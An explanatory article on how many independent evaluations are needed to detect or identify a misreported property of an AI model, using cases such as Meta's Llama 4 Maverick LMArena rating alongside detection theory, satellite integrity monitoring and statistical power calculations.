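# How many independent evaluations are needed to detect a misreported property of an AI model

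## What a misreported property is and what a second evaluation adds

AI developers publish claims about the models they release, such as a score on a mathematics test, the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, or a finding that it cannot help anyone build a weapon. Most readers cannot check these claims themselves, so they depend on evaluations. An evaluation is one measurement of a model's property by one evaluator under stated conditions. If the developer is the only evaluator, readers cannot tell a false claim from a true one. Further evaluations can expose a false claim, and the number needed depends on how noisy the measurements are, whether the evaluators share mistakes, and how far the developer controls what they see.

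### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Maverick, a mid-sized model in its Llama 4 family, for anyone to download. In the announcement, Meta reported a rating of 1417 for Maverick on LMArena, a public leaderboard also known as Chatbot Arena. Visitors to LMArena type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A model's rating rises when it wins these votes. Maverick's reported rating put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

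The announcement attached that rating to an "experimental chat version". According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), researchers who read Meta's documentation noticed that Meta had tuned this version for conversation and that it was not the version people could download. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the contests, in which the tuned model gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. LMArena also tested the released version, which stood 32nd by 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The fall of thirty places from second place somewhat overstates the gap, since neighbouring models on the leaderboard often differ by very little. The released model was still respectable, and Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks it 15th on a separate index of the 101 models Epoch was tracking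 at the time.

A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a different accusation, that Meta had trained the models on test questions, and attributed the uneven quality users saw to implementations that still needed stabilising. Neither statement contradicts the claim that the tested and released versions were different models. In January 2026 Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged* relayed an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. This admission covers more than the LMArena episode, but it comes from a senior insider rather than a participant. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a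 researcher like me what to do* notes that LeCun had said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, and he was leaving the company on poor terms.

### Five kinds of misreport

A misreport is a published result that differs from the model's true property by more than honest measurement error, even if no one meant to deceive. Whether a result is a misreport depends on which model and which property the claim is about. The experimental version of Maverick did earn the 1417 rating, but the rating became a misreport once readers took it to describe the Maverick they could download. The independent researcher Simon Willison complained to The Verge that he could not use the model that earned the score.

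Reporting results from a different model than the one released is a kind of misreport that is fairly easy to catch once outsiders have the released model. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), revised that September, allows only publicly available models on the leaderboard. Votes collected before a model's release now count as preliminary until enough new ones arrive.

A cruder kind of misreporting is to invent a number without measuring anything. Outsiders can rarely prove that this happened. The FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, brought a case that comes close against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. Independent testing found 53 percent accuracy on general-purpose content, about what a coin toss would achieve on an even mix of human and machine text. The FTC alleged that the claim was "false, misleading, or non-substantiated", which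 leaves open whether anyone made the figure up. It also alleged that the underlying model could effectively classify only academic writing, so someone may have measured 98 percent on essays. The second evaluation showed that the detector was much less accurate than advertised on general-purpose content, but not whether the figure was invented. The FTC's final order bars Workado from advertising the effectiveness of such products without competent and reliable evidence, and requires it to keep that evidence.

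A developer can also mislead with real numbers by running many tests and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on LMArena before releasing Llama 4 and was not required to publish all their scores. The top score in such a batch partly reflects luck, which does not carry over to a new test. Arena, as LMArena is now called, replied that every developer may test variants this way and that new votes soon remove the advantage. Both sides agree that the practice inflates scores, but they disagree sharply about how much. Both also have an interest in the dispute: Arena runs the leaderboard, and several of the critics worked at Cohere, whose models compete on it.

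A reported score can also mislead when the test conditions are undisclosed. The same model scores differently depending on its harness (the software, prompts and tools through which an evaluator tests it) and on settings such as temperature, which governs how much randomness enters its choice of words. A developer who picks a generous set-up and doesn't disclose it leaves readers to assume an ordinary one. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) assembled about 102,000 published results and grouped them by model, benchmark and scoring rule. It found that 96.5% of the groups lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test, and 93.9% lacked the temperature. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries supplied none of the basic settings, against 16.6% for the outsiders'. Most of these omissions are probably innocent,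 but they still make a flattering set-up hard to spot.

The last kind is honest error, meaning a mistake in running or scoring the test that pushes the result further off than chance would. Outside evaluators make these mistakes too. The testing company Artificial Analysis first gave Scout, a smaller model in the same family as Maverick, 36 points on its index because its scoring software was rejecting multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A". The Decoder reported that Scout rose to 43 once the company accepted that phrasing, while Maverick moved only from 49 to 50. For the few days before the correction, a developer that had published 43 for Scout would have appeared to be cheating.

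*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a widespread assumption that developers choose training examples closely resembling the problems in SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark. A score obtained that way can be accurate and still be a very poor measure of programming skill. Whether it counts as a misreport depends on whether the developer claimed only the score or the skill as well, so evaluators need to establish what was claimed before deciding how many evaluations are needed.

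It is unclear how often developers do any of this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models' estimated capabilities on benchmarks that leading laboratories publicise with their capabilities on benchmarks they do not, and finds no statistically significant sign of tuning or selective reporting. This is some reassurance about scores in general, but much weaker evidence about any one claim, because an average over many models can easily hide a single case like Maverick.

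### What evaluations measure, and who runs them

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as how many mathematics problems it solves or whether it can find and exploit a software flaw. A safety evaluation measures how likely a model is to cause harm, for instance by testing how often it refuses dangerous requests and whether it still refuses when a user tries to trick it. The two overlap, because a low score on a capability test can support the claim that a model cannot help make a weapon.

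This matters for misreporting because it changes whether a developer is tempted to report a score that is too high or too low. A developer selling a coding assistant gains from a score that is too high, while one reassuring a regulator about weapons gains from one that is too low. Low scores are also easier to produce, because a developer can get one from a half-hearted test without inventing any results. If one outside evaluator draws out the dangerous behaviour, that refutes the claim that the model lacks it, but one outside evaluator's failure to do so proves little.

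Developers run most of the evaluations published when their models launch. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, name several outside evaluators: two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the research organisations METR, Epoch AI, Apollo Research and RAND. Commercial testers such as Artificial Analysis and LMArena also regularly publish scores for public models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, credit the two government bodies with finding safety problems before release, which developers then fixed.

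Two evaluators seldom publish results for the same model and benchmark. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of nearly 50,000 model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. In the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold just over half the time. That threshold doesn't account for chance variation, so many of those differences may be harmless.

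### Detection and identification

Suppose a developer states that its model refuses 95% of the requests in a fixed harmful set, and an outside evaluator runs the same set under the same conditions and gets 80%. If we assume for simplicity that an honest evaluation gives the exact rate, at least one of the two results is false. Detection means establishing that at least one result is false, and here two results were enough.

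The two results don't show which one is false. The developer may have inflated its figure, or the outsider's scoring software may have counted polite refusals as compliance, much as Artificial Analysis's software threw out correct answers. Now a third evaluator also gets 80%. If at most one of the three results can be false, the developer's figure is false and the true rate is 80%, because a true rate of 95% would make both outside results wrong. Identification means establishing which result is false, and so recovering the true value.

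This argument works only if at most one result is false. If two may be false, perhaps because both outsiders downloaded the same faulty scoring software, then 95% could still be right and the third evaluation has not settled anything. If the third result had been 88%, all three results would have differed, so at least two would have been wrong and the assumption of at most one false result would have failed.

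Four symbols keep track of all this.

- N is the number of results, including the developer's own. In the refusal example it went from 2 to 3.
- M is the number of outside evaluations, those run by someone other than the developer. When the developer supplies one result, M = N − 1.
- f is the largest number of results that may be false. Nobody measures f. It is an assumption about how bad things could be, and it covers the outsiders' results as well as the developer's.
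- k is the number of unknown quantities that determine the results. When everyone measures the same refusal rate, k = 1.

As a second example of k, suppose that two underlying abilities, one for mathematics and one for coding, determine a model's scores on several different tests. Then k = 2. Some combination of the two abilities will usually fit any two scores, even misreported ones, just as a straight line can pass through any two points. It therefore usually takes a third score to reveal an inconsistency. With more unknowns, it takes more results before a misreported one contradicts the others, so the minimum counts depend on k as well as on f.

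### What "independent" can mean

People who call for independent evaluations may have different kinds of independence in mind. One is financial independence. Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of auditors' financial ties, contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for staff who move between the two sides. Another is a separate test, with the evaluator's own questions and scoring. A third is separate access, where the evaluator reaches the model through a route the developer does not manage. This is rare for unreleased models because developers usually grant access under private contracts and can substantially influence the evaluation's timing, scope and publication.

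The fourth meaning of independence is separate errors. Two evaluations have separate errors if learning that one is wrong gives no reason to suspect the other. The calculations for detection and identification require this kind of independence. Pay, tests and access matter because they can lead evaluations to share errors. An evaluator can be independent in one respect but not in another. For example, a government institute that takes no money from a developer is independent in pay, but it still depends on the developer for access if it tests whatever model the developer's servers supply.

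The Maverick case shows how much this choice can matter. LMArena ranked the model second and later 32nd, using the same voting method both times. Only the source of the model had changed. A different, independently funded evaluator might well have confirmed the high rank if it had tested the experimental version.

### Repeating a test and adding an evaluator

Repeating one evaluator's test serves a different purpose from bringing in a new evaluator. Repetition shows how much an evaluator's score varies by chance. For example, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one small model, Aya-Vision-8B, to LMArena without telling the organisers that they were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models scored between them. Arena correctly objected that the margins of error, about 20 points either way for each copy, overlap. The 17-point gap is ordinary noise,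 but a developer can exploit such noise by publishing only the higher score.

A second evaluator can show whether the score depends on who ran the test and how, which repeating the same evaluation cannot. If one run of the test that gave Scout 36 points has a standard error of 2 points, its score will typically be about 2 points away from the average that unlimited runs under the same conditions would give. Averaging four runs halves the standard error to 1 point, and averaging a hundred cuts it to 0.2. But with the faulty scoring software still in place, the average of a hundred runs would still have been close to 36, seven points too low. One run by a second evaluator with its own scoring software would probably have scored near 43, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

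## The minimum number when every honest result is exact

If every honest evaluation returns the model's true value exactly, two different results for the same property cannot both be honest. The number of evaluations needed then depends only on how many results may be false (f) and how many unknown quantities the honest results depend on (k). Real scores are noisy, which makes false results harder to detect, so these minimums are lower bounds.

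### One property measured N times

Suppose the true refusal rate is 80% in the earlier example, where the developer reports 95%. If up to f results may be false, any f + 1 results include at least one honest result, which is 80%. A false result differs from the true value by definition, so it also differs from the honest result, and anyone who compares the two will notice. With only f results, all of them could be false and agree on 95%. The smallest number that guarantees detection is therefore N = f + 1. The developer supplies one of these results, so M = f outside evaluations are needed.

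Identifying the true value takes more results than detecting a misreport, because a disagreement can have more than one explanation. Suppose that up to two results may be false and that four results are 95%, 95%, 80% and 80%. The developer may have reported a false 95% and persuaded one evaluator to repeat it, or two outside evaluators may have got a false 80% by running the same faulty scoring software. Both explanations require two false results, so the four results fit them equally well. A fifth result of 80% would establish that the true rate is 80%, because a true rate of 95% would then require three false results.

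The same reasoning works for any f. Among 2f + 1 results, at least f + 1 are honest and equal to the true value, while a wrong value can appear at most f times, so the majority value is the true one. Among 2f results, f false ones can share a wrong value and tie with the honest ones. Identification therefore needs N = 2f + 1, or M = 2f outside evaluations. Computer engineers use the same formula when they run a calculation on several machines and take a vote. Lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison give the total as f faulty components plus f + 1 good ones, or 2f + 1.

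Fewer results are sometimes enough. If the four results had been 95%, 70%, 80% and 80%, a true rate of 95% or 70% would make three results false, so the true rate would have to be 80%. 2f + 1 results are necessary only because false results might agree with each other. Unrelated errors rarely produce the same wrong number, but evaluators who collude or share faulty software can easily report the same one.

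If f + 1 of the 2f + 1 results are false and agree, they win the vote. Suppose a reader assumes that at most one of three results is false, but the developer and one outsider both falsely report 95% while an honest evaluator reports 80%. The majority rule returns 95% and labels the honest evaluator's result false. The reader can't tell from the numbers that the assumption has failed, because the same three would have appeared if the true rate were 95% and the third evaluator had blundered. Detection is more robust, because three results are enough to detect up to two false ones, and these three do disagree. A reader who isn't sure about f should probably conclude only that at least one result is false, without saying which.

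### Several unknowns

Evaluators often run different tests on the same model. If the scores depend on a few shared abilities, a false score on one test can still clash with honest scores on the others. We can write the results as

y = Ax + e

Here y is the list of N results and x is the list of k unknowns. A is a table of known numbers (a matrix) with one row per result, and each row gives the weight of every unknown in that result. The last term, e, lists the errors, of which at most f are nonzero, but those can be any size. When k = 1 and everyone measures the same property, every row of A is the number 1.

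Lee, Shim and Eun (2018), in *On Redundant Observability*, study this equation for control systems in which an attacker may have corrupted some of the sensors. Their theorem gives exact conditions for both tasks:

- Up to f false results are detectable exactly when the unknowns have only one solution after we delete any f results.
- Up to f false results are identifiable exactly when the unknowns have only one solution after we delete any 2f results.

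To prove the condition for detection, suppose first that it fails. Then we can delete some f results so that two different values of the unknowns, x and x′, both fit the remaining results. Let x be the truth, and suppose someone replaces the f deleted results with the numbers that x′ would have produced. All N results now fit x′ exactly, so no comparison among them will reveal a contradiction.

Now suppose the condition holds, and some value x′ fits every result in a set with at most f false ones. We delete the false results, plus enough honest ones to bring the total to f deletions. The remaining results are all honest, so they fit the true value x as well as x′. Only one value can fit them, so x′ = x. Every deleted result therefore also matches the truth, so none of them was false. This means that if a set contains at least one and at most f false results, no single value can fit the whole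 set.

Identification fails when two different values can explain the same results. Suppose x₁ and x₂ can each explain the results if at most f of them are false. Then both values fit all but at most 2f of the results. If only one value fits those remaining results, x₁ and x₂ must be equal. But if two different values fit what remains after some 2f results are deleted, identification can fail. When half of the deleted results match x₁ and the other half match x₂, either half could be the false one, as with the four refusal rates of 95%, 95%, 80% and 80%.

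It takes at least k results to solve for k unknowns. In the best case, any k results from the set of tests are enough, a property mathematicians call general position. Detection then requires N − f to be at least k, so the minimum is N = k + f. Identification requires N − 2f to be at least k, so the minimum is N = k + 2f. No other choice of tests can lower either minimum.

| Unknowns (k) | Possible false results (f) | Results to detect (k + f) | Results to identify (k + 2f) |
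|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 8 |

Each extra unknown costs one result, whichever task we have in mind. Each extra false result costs one for detection and two for identification.

Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015), in *Secure State Estimation*, derive the same counts using error-correcting codes, which are used to repair garbled messages. In general position, two different values of the unknowns can produce at most k − 1 identical results, so their lists of results differ in at least N − k + 1 places. A forger must change all of those places to pass off one value as another without contradiction. Up to N − k false results are therefore detectable. They are also identifiable if they number less than half of N − k + 1, because the reported list is then closer to the true list than to the list for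 any other value. Mishra and colleagues point out that this argument works whenever any set of results of a certain size is enough to determine the unknowns, even if the results aren't weighted sums of them. This is helpful for AI because test scores rarely rise in a straight line with ability.

### A worked example with two abilities

Suppose a model's scores depend on two abilities, mathematics (a) and coding (b), with true values a = 60 and b = 40. The developer runs three tests and inflates the coding score from 40 to 58.

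| Test | Formula | Honest score | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | a | 60 | 60 |
| Coding | b | 40 | 58 |
| Mixed | (a + b)/2 | 50 | 50 |

With k = 2 and f = 1, three results are enough for detection, as expected. The mathematics and coding scores imply a mixed score of 59, but the reported mixed score is 50.

The residual measures this kind of conflict for any number of tests. It is the part of the results that no value of the unknowns can explain. To find it, choose the values of a and b that come closest to all the results (by making the sum of the squared gaps as small as possible) and subtract the scores they predict. The closest fit here is a = 57 and b = 55, which predicts scores of 57, 55 and 56. The residual is therefore 3, 3 and −6. In symbols, with Aᵀ for A with its rows and columns swapped, the formula of Lee and colleagues is

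r = y − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀy

They prove that whenever f false results are detectable, the residual is zero if and only if every result is honest.

In this example the biggest part of the residual falls on the mixed test, whose score is honest. A reader who blamed the result with the largest residual would accuse the wrong evaluator. In fact, with these three tests the residual always has the proportions 1, 1 and −2, whichever score is false. The numbers have three explanations, each with a single false result:

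- The coding score is false, and the true abilities are 60 and 40.
- The mathematics score is false, and the true abilities are 42 and 58.
- The mixed score is false, and the true abilities are 60 and 58.

Now add a fourth test, weighted towards mathematics, with the formula (3a + b)/4 and an honest score of 55. Any two of the four scores can be solved for a and b, so there are six pairs to try. The three pairs without the coding score all give 60 and 40. The three pairs with it give three different answers, each of which contradicts two reported scores. Since at most one score can be false, the true values must be 60 and 40, and the coding score is the false one. Lee and colleagues prove that this search works in general. If f errors are identifiable, a candidate solution is the true one exactly when it contradicts at most f results. The number of combinations grows quickly with N, but twenty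 results produce only thousands, which a computer can easily check.

If two scores may be false, five tests can fail to show which ones are. Mishra and colleagues describe such a case for sensors, and the same can happen with the two abilities here. Suppose a fifth test leans towards coding, with the formula (a + 3b)/4, and the reported scores are 60 for mathematics, 60 for coding, 50 for the mixed test, and 55 for each of the two leaning tests. Abilities of 60 in mathematics and 40 in coding fit every score except those for coding and the test leaning towards coding, while abilities of 40 and 60 fit every score except those for mathematics and the test leaning towards mathematics. Both explanations require two false scores, so the five tests can't decide between them. The formula k + 2f gives six, and a sixth test in general position would settle which explanation is right.

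All of this assumes that the matrix is known. For AI tests, the true weights are unknown, so researchers have to estimate both the weights and k from the scores of many models.

### A false result that hides

Running many tests does not help if they are the wrong tests. Suppose four evaluators test the same model, three on mathematics alone and one on coding alone. With k = 2 and f = 1, the formula k + 2f suggests that four results are enough to identify a false one. The reported scores are 60, 60, 60 and 58, and the coding score is again false. The residual is zero because abilities of 60 and 58 fit all four scores. It would also have been zero if the developer had claimed 70 or 90 for coding.

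The theorem's condition for detection fails because the three results other than the coding result do not constrain b at all. The false score changes the results exactly as a real improvement in coding would. The same four tests would detect a false mathematics score, because the other two mathematics scores would agree with each other and contradict it. An audit can therefore test one property thoroughly and be unable to detect a false score for another, and the total number of evaluations does not show this.

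Testing mathematics and coding separately can also require more tests. Identifying one false result of either kind takes six pure tests, three in each subject. Four tests in general position are enough, because every score helps to check every other. This saving depends on knowing how much weight each test gives to each subject, so an evaluator who doubts the weights may reasonably prefer the six pure tests.

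### Satellite navigation

GPS receivers approved for instrument flight can run a check of this kind, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), to find a faulty satellite. A receiver solves for four unknowns, its three position coordinates and its clock error, and each satellite supplies one measurement. According to the FAA's *Air Navigation*, a chapter in the US aviation regulator's manual for pilots, a receiver needs five satellites to detect a fault and six to exclude the faulty satellite and keep navigating. These numbers are k + f and k + 2f with k = 4 and f = 1. According to slides that the FAA (2009) presented in Lima, a receiver built to exclude faults can still detect them, but not exclude them, when only five satellites are in view.

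The receiver does this itself because ground operators can take up to two hours to detect and correct a bad signal. Outside evaluators likewise don't need to wait for a developer to correct its own figures.

The FAA warns pilots that the check may be unavailable even when there are enough satellites, because the satellites are poorly positioned. Poor positioning is the physical equivalent of a badly chosen matrix.

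Most civil aviation versions of RAIM allow for only one faulty satellite. Navipedia's *RAIM* (2011), an entry in the European Space Agency's encyclopaedia of satellite navigation, notes that this assumption becomes questionable as more satellites come into view. The same is true as evaluators are added. Suppose each result independently has a 10% chance of being false. The chance that two or more are false is about 3% among three results but 26% among ten, so assuming at most one false result (f = 1) is much less safe with ten. However, an analyst with ten results can identify up to four false ones, and the chance of five or more is only about 0.2%, so extra evaluations are valuable if the analyst uses them to allow for a larger f.

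### Why Byzantine agreement needs 3f + 1

Some readers may know a larger number, 3f + 1, from computer science. It comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which a commander sends an order to his lieutenants by messenger. Some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one he sent.

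If one of three generals may be a traitor, no method can guarantee both that loyal lieutenants obey a loyal commander and that they all follow the same order. Suppose a loyal lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the other lieutenant says the commander told him to retreat. The first lieutenant cannot tell whether the commander sent two different orders or the other lieutenant is lying, so he has to attack in case the commander is loyal. By the same reasoning, a loyal lieutenant who hears "retreat" from the commander has to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore split two loyal lieutenants by sending them different orders. Lamport and colleagues extend this to f traitors by dividing the generals into three groups of at most f, and show that no method works with fewer than 3f + 1 generals.

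The extra f is needed because the messages are private. If the generals sign their orders and nobody can forge a signature, the lieutenants can show each other what they received, and two different orders with the commander's signature expose him. The 3f + 1 limit then disappears. A published table of evaluation results has much the same effect, because every reader sees the same N numbers and doesn't have to rely on another reader's report of them. When everyone measures the same property, 2f + 1 results are enough to identify the false ones in such a table.

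The larger number could matter to a group of evaluators who exchange results privately and must act together, for instance to warn the public. Keeping a shared, signed record would be cheaper for them than recruiting another f members. Lamport and colleagues also point out that a majority vote among computers is reliable only if all the working computers receive the same input. Similarly, evaluators must all test the same model, and a developer that controls access can prevent this.

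### One trusted source

So far, any result might be false. Now suppose the developer cannot influence one source, for example because a reliable laboratory tested a copy of the model that the developer cannot alter. If this laboratory finds a refusal rate of 80%, the true rate is 80%, even if the developer and nine outsiders all report 95%. With one unknown, a single trusted result is enough to identify every false result, regardless of f.

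With several unknowns, one trusted result helps much less. In the example with three tests, even if the mathematics score of 60 is known to be correct, either the coding score or the mixed score could still be false. Identifying the false score still takes a fourth result, because the trusted score only replaces an ordinary one. According to the FAA, a GPS receiver can likewise use an altitude reading from a barometric altimeter in place of one satellite, so it needs only four satellites to detect a fault and five to exclude the faulty satellite. The FAA also tells pilots not to use the altitude calculated by GPS itself, because its large errors would invalidate the check.

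The number of evaluations needed falls sharply only when the trusted results are enough on their own to determine all the unknowns. If the mathematics and coding scores are both trusted, the evaluator can work out what every other test result should be and compare it with the reported one. An evaluator who can run only a few trusted tests should therefore test each ability once before testing any ability twice.

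Relying on a trusted source means judging one laboratory and one copy of the model instead of judging f. This is often easier, but if the judgement is wrong, no number of honest evaluators will correct it.

### What the rules assume

All of these formulas assume a known f, which no set of results can confirm. Widely scattered results can show that f was set too low, but f + 1 false results that agree can look exactly like an honest majority. People therefore have to choose f from what they know about who paid the evaluators, whose software they used and how they accessed the model.

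The bound must also cover mistakes that evaluators share. If five evaluators use the same faulty scoring software, one bug makes all five results false, and f must be at least five. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a paper on AI systems that review the work of other AI systems, notes that an auditor that always makes the same mistakes as another adds nothing. It cites a case in which nine language models from seven model families, acting as judges, provided about as much information as two independent votes. Nine results are ordinarily enough to identify four false ones, but two are too few to identify any. The comparison is loose because the figure of two describes how the judges' errors overlap on average, not in the worst case, but it shows that the number of evaluators can greatly overstate how much independent evidence they provide.

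Finally, honest results must be exact, but for some claims they differ widely. If several honest evaluators fail to draw out a dangerous ability and one succeeds, the success shows that the model has the ability, but a majority vote would give the opposite answer. The problem is milder for ordinary scores. Under a strict reading of the f + 1 rule, at least one of LMArena's ratings for the two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B would be false, although the gap between them was ordinary noise. When scores are noisy, evaluators need to set a threshold and treat smaller gaps as chance.

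## The number needed when results are noisy

A gap between two noisy results suggests a misreport only if it is larger than the gaps honest evaluators usually produce. The number of evaluations needed therefore depends on how large the misreport is compared with those usual gaps.

### How far honest results differ

Evaluators can run even a simple benchmark in different ways. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level science questions, each with four answer choices. An evaluator only has to word the instructions and set a few options such as temperature. Yet Epoch AI found that four popular software packages for running GPQA Diamond each word the instructions differently, and that their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. OpenAI maintains two of the packages and uses a temperature of 0.5 in one and 1.0 in the other.

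When Epoch varied the wording and temperature for gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. Repeating a single set-up produced a similar spread, so these choices may have made no difference. Temperature can matter more on other tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of a true-or-false test on which a model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from question to question between one third and certainty. The model averages 67% at temperature 1 but 75% at temperature 0, where it always gives its likelier answer. Two honest evaluators could disagree by 8 points because of this one setting.

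The harness matters far more when the model has to use tools. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that requires tool use, Epoch reports that changing the harness alone moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The interface used to access the model can matter just as much. MiniMax, a model developer, reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a test with simulated users.

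Companies that host downloadable models don't all do it equally well. Epoch ran several such models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, averaging four runs each, and every model's score depended on the host. Some hosts cut answers short or rejected requests, which Epoch counted as wrong answers in this experiment. One host never received the reasoning effort setting, so low, medium and high effort all gave the same score. Hosts served a newer model noticeably worse than an established one, which is unfortunate because people most want to check a developer's claims just after a release.

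All of this is between-evaluator variation, meaning differences among honest results that come from how each evaluator ran the test, not from chance in a single run. Published scores also vary between evaluators. Reuel and colleagues found scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, that ranged from 84.7% on the website LLM Stats to 98.9% from Artificial Analysis. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, they found 20.9% and 61.8% for "Llama 3.2", but that name covers models of very different sizes and the two organisations may not have tested the same one. Of the 166 models with MMLU-Pro scores from more than one organisation, they list only six whose scores differed by more than their 5% threshold.

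In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of such differences. They re-ran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a test suite that releases its results question by question, and compared each question's score with the official one. On WikiFact, a test of factual recall, about 92% of the scores matched, and random variation in the answers could explain the rest. On a reasoning test, the official answers from the model Pythia were blank and scored zero, while the new run produced real answers with low scores. On a third test, a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows, so the same instructions selected entirely different examples. Batzner and colleagues also cite two scores for Meta's LLaMA 65B on the knowledge test MMLU, 63.7 and 48.8, from different harnesses.

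### Comparing developers' scores with outside scores

Epoch AI has checked developers' claims on GPQA Diamond. For each of eight developers, it took the best model it had tested and compared the developer's published score with its own. It treated its own score as the true value and used the standard error of its test to check whether the two scores differed by more than chance would explain.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Gap | Epoch's standard error |
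|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the gaps exceeds one standard error, and a gap would have to be almost two standard errors to be statistically significant. Epoch concluded that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically. Mistral had published no score of its own, so Epoch used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed.

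This is good evidence against large misreports on GPQA Diamond, but not against small ones. With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, only gaps of roughly 4 to 6 points would have been significant. If Meta had inflated Maverick's score by 5 points, Epoch's test would have had a 43% chance of flagging it. For an inflation of 3 points, the chance would have been 19%. The seven developer-reported figures average 1.1 points above Epoch's, and six of them are higher. If each figure were equally likely to fall above or below Epoch's, at least six of the seven would be higher about 6% of the time, so this only hints at slight inflation. The test also covers only one benchmark, which leaves evaluators few choices about how to run it, and Maverick passed even though its LMArena rating had misled readers.

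SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a project from an AI safety research fellowship, did find a difference in a broader comparison of 194 pairs of scores, each with one score from the developer and one from an independent evaluator. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6). Donahue (2026) adds in *About This Project* that only 15 of more than 400 benchmarks had enough data to compare, and that American and Chinese developers did not differ significantly.

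The 5-point average should be treated with caution. SPAR's *How We Built This* says that a language model matched the names of models and benchmarks across sources. It also lists problems found in an audit of the method, including arbitrary cut-offs for outliers. It gives an example of a matched pair with a gap of 0.2 points and calls this typical of the average bias, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 5.0. Even if the average is right, it need not reflect dishonesty, because developers often choose the set-up that suits their model, while an independent tester such as Artificial Analysis uses a standard one for every model.

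If the 194 pairs are unrelated, a confidence interval this wide also implies that individual gaps typically lie about 11 points from the average. This figure includes chance, variation between evaluators and any real misreports, so it overstates the differences between honest results. It still suggests that a gap of 5 or even 10 points between a developer and one outside evaluator is fairly ordinary when their set-ups differ.

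### How many evaluations a misreport takes

Let s be the standard error of one outside evaluation and δ (delta) the size of the misreport, both in points. Suppose for now that the developer's figure contains no chance error. Any gap between it and an honest outside score then comes from error in the outside evaluation or from a misreport.

An evaluator who flags every gap larger than 1.96s, in either direction, will by chance flag 5% of developers' true claims. Statisticians call this a two-sided 5% test.

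If the developer has overstated the score by δ, the gaps cluster around δ instead of zero. In a bell curve, 80% of outcomes lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below the centre. For the evaluator to have an 80% chance of flagging the misreport, δ must therefore exceed the threshold by 0.84s, which gives

δ = (1.96 + 0.84)s = 2.8s

The 80% is called the power of the test. For a standard error of 2.8 points, as in Epoch's test of Maverick, the smallest misreport that one outside evaluation can detect with 80% power is 2.8 × 2.8, or about 7.8 points. (The two 2.8s are the same by coincidence.)

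More outside evaluations lower this number. If M evaluations have independent errors, their average has a standard error of s/√M. Replacing s with s/√M and solving for M gives

M = (2.8s/δ)²

For a misreport of 5 points, M is (7.8/5)², or about 2.5, so detecting it takes three outside evaluations. A 3-point misreport takes seven, and a 1-point misreport takes 62. Halving the misreport roughly quadruples the number needed.

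Few claims receive nearly this much checking. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on downloadable language models and found that only eight included any third-party evaluation. In 22 of the 40, some or all of the scores for competing models came from other reports, which may have used different test conditions.

### When the developer's figure is noisy too

A developer's score usually comes from a test much like the outside evaluators', so it also has a standard error. If that error is also s, the gap between the developer's figure and the average of M outside evaluations has a standard error of s√(1 + 1/M). With s at 2.8 points, one outside evaluation has 80% power only for misreports of at least 11.1 points, compared with 7.8 if the developer's figure had no error.

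Adding evaluators reduces the 1/M term but not the 1, which comes from the developer's own measurement error. Even with unlimited outside evaluations, the smallest detectable misreport is therefore 7.8 points. The evaluators would then know the true value exactly, but if the developer's figure were 5 points too high, they couldn't tell whether the developer had misreported it or had got a lucky result.

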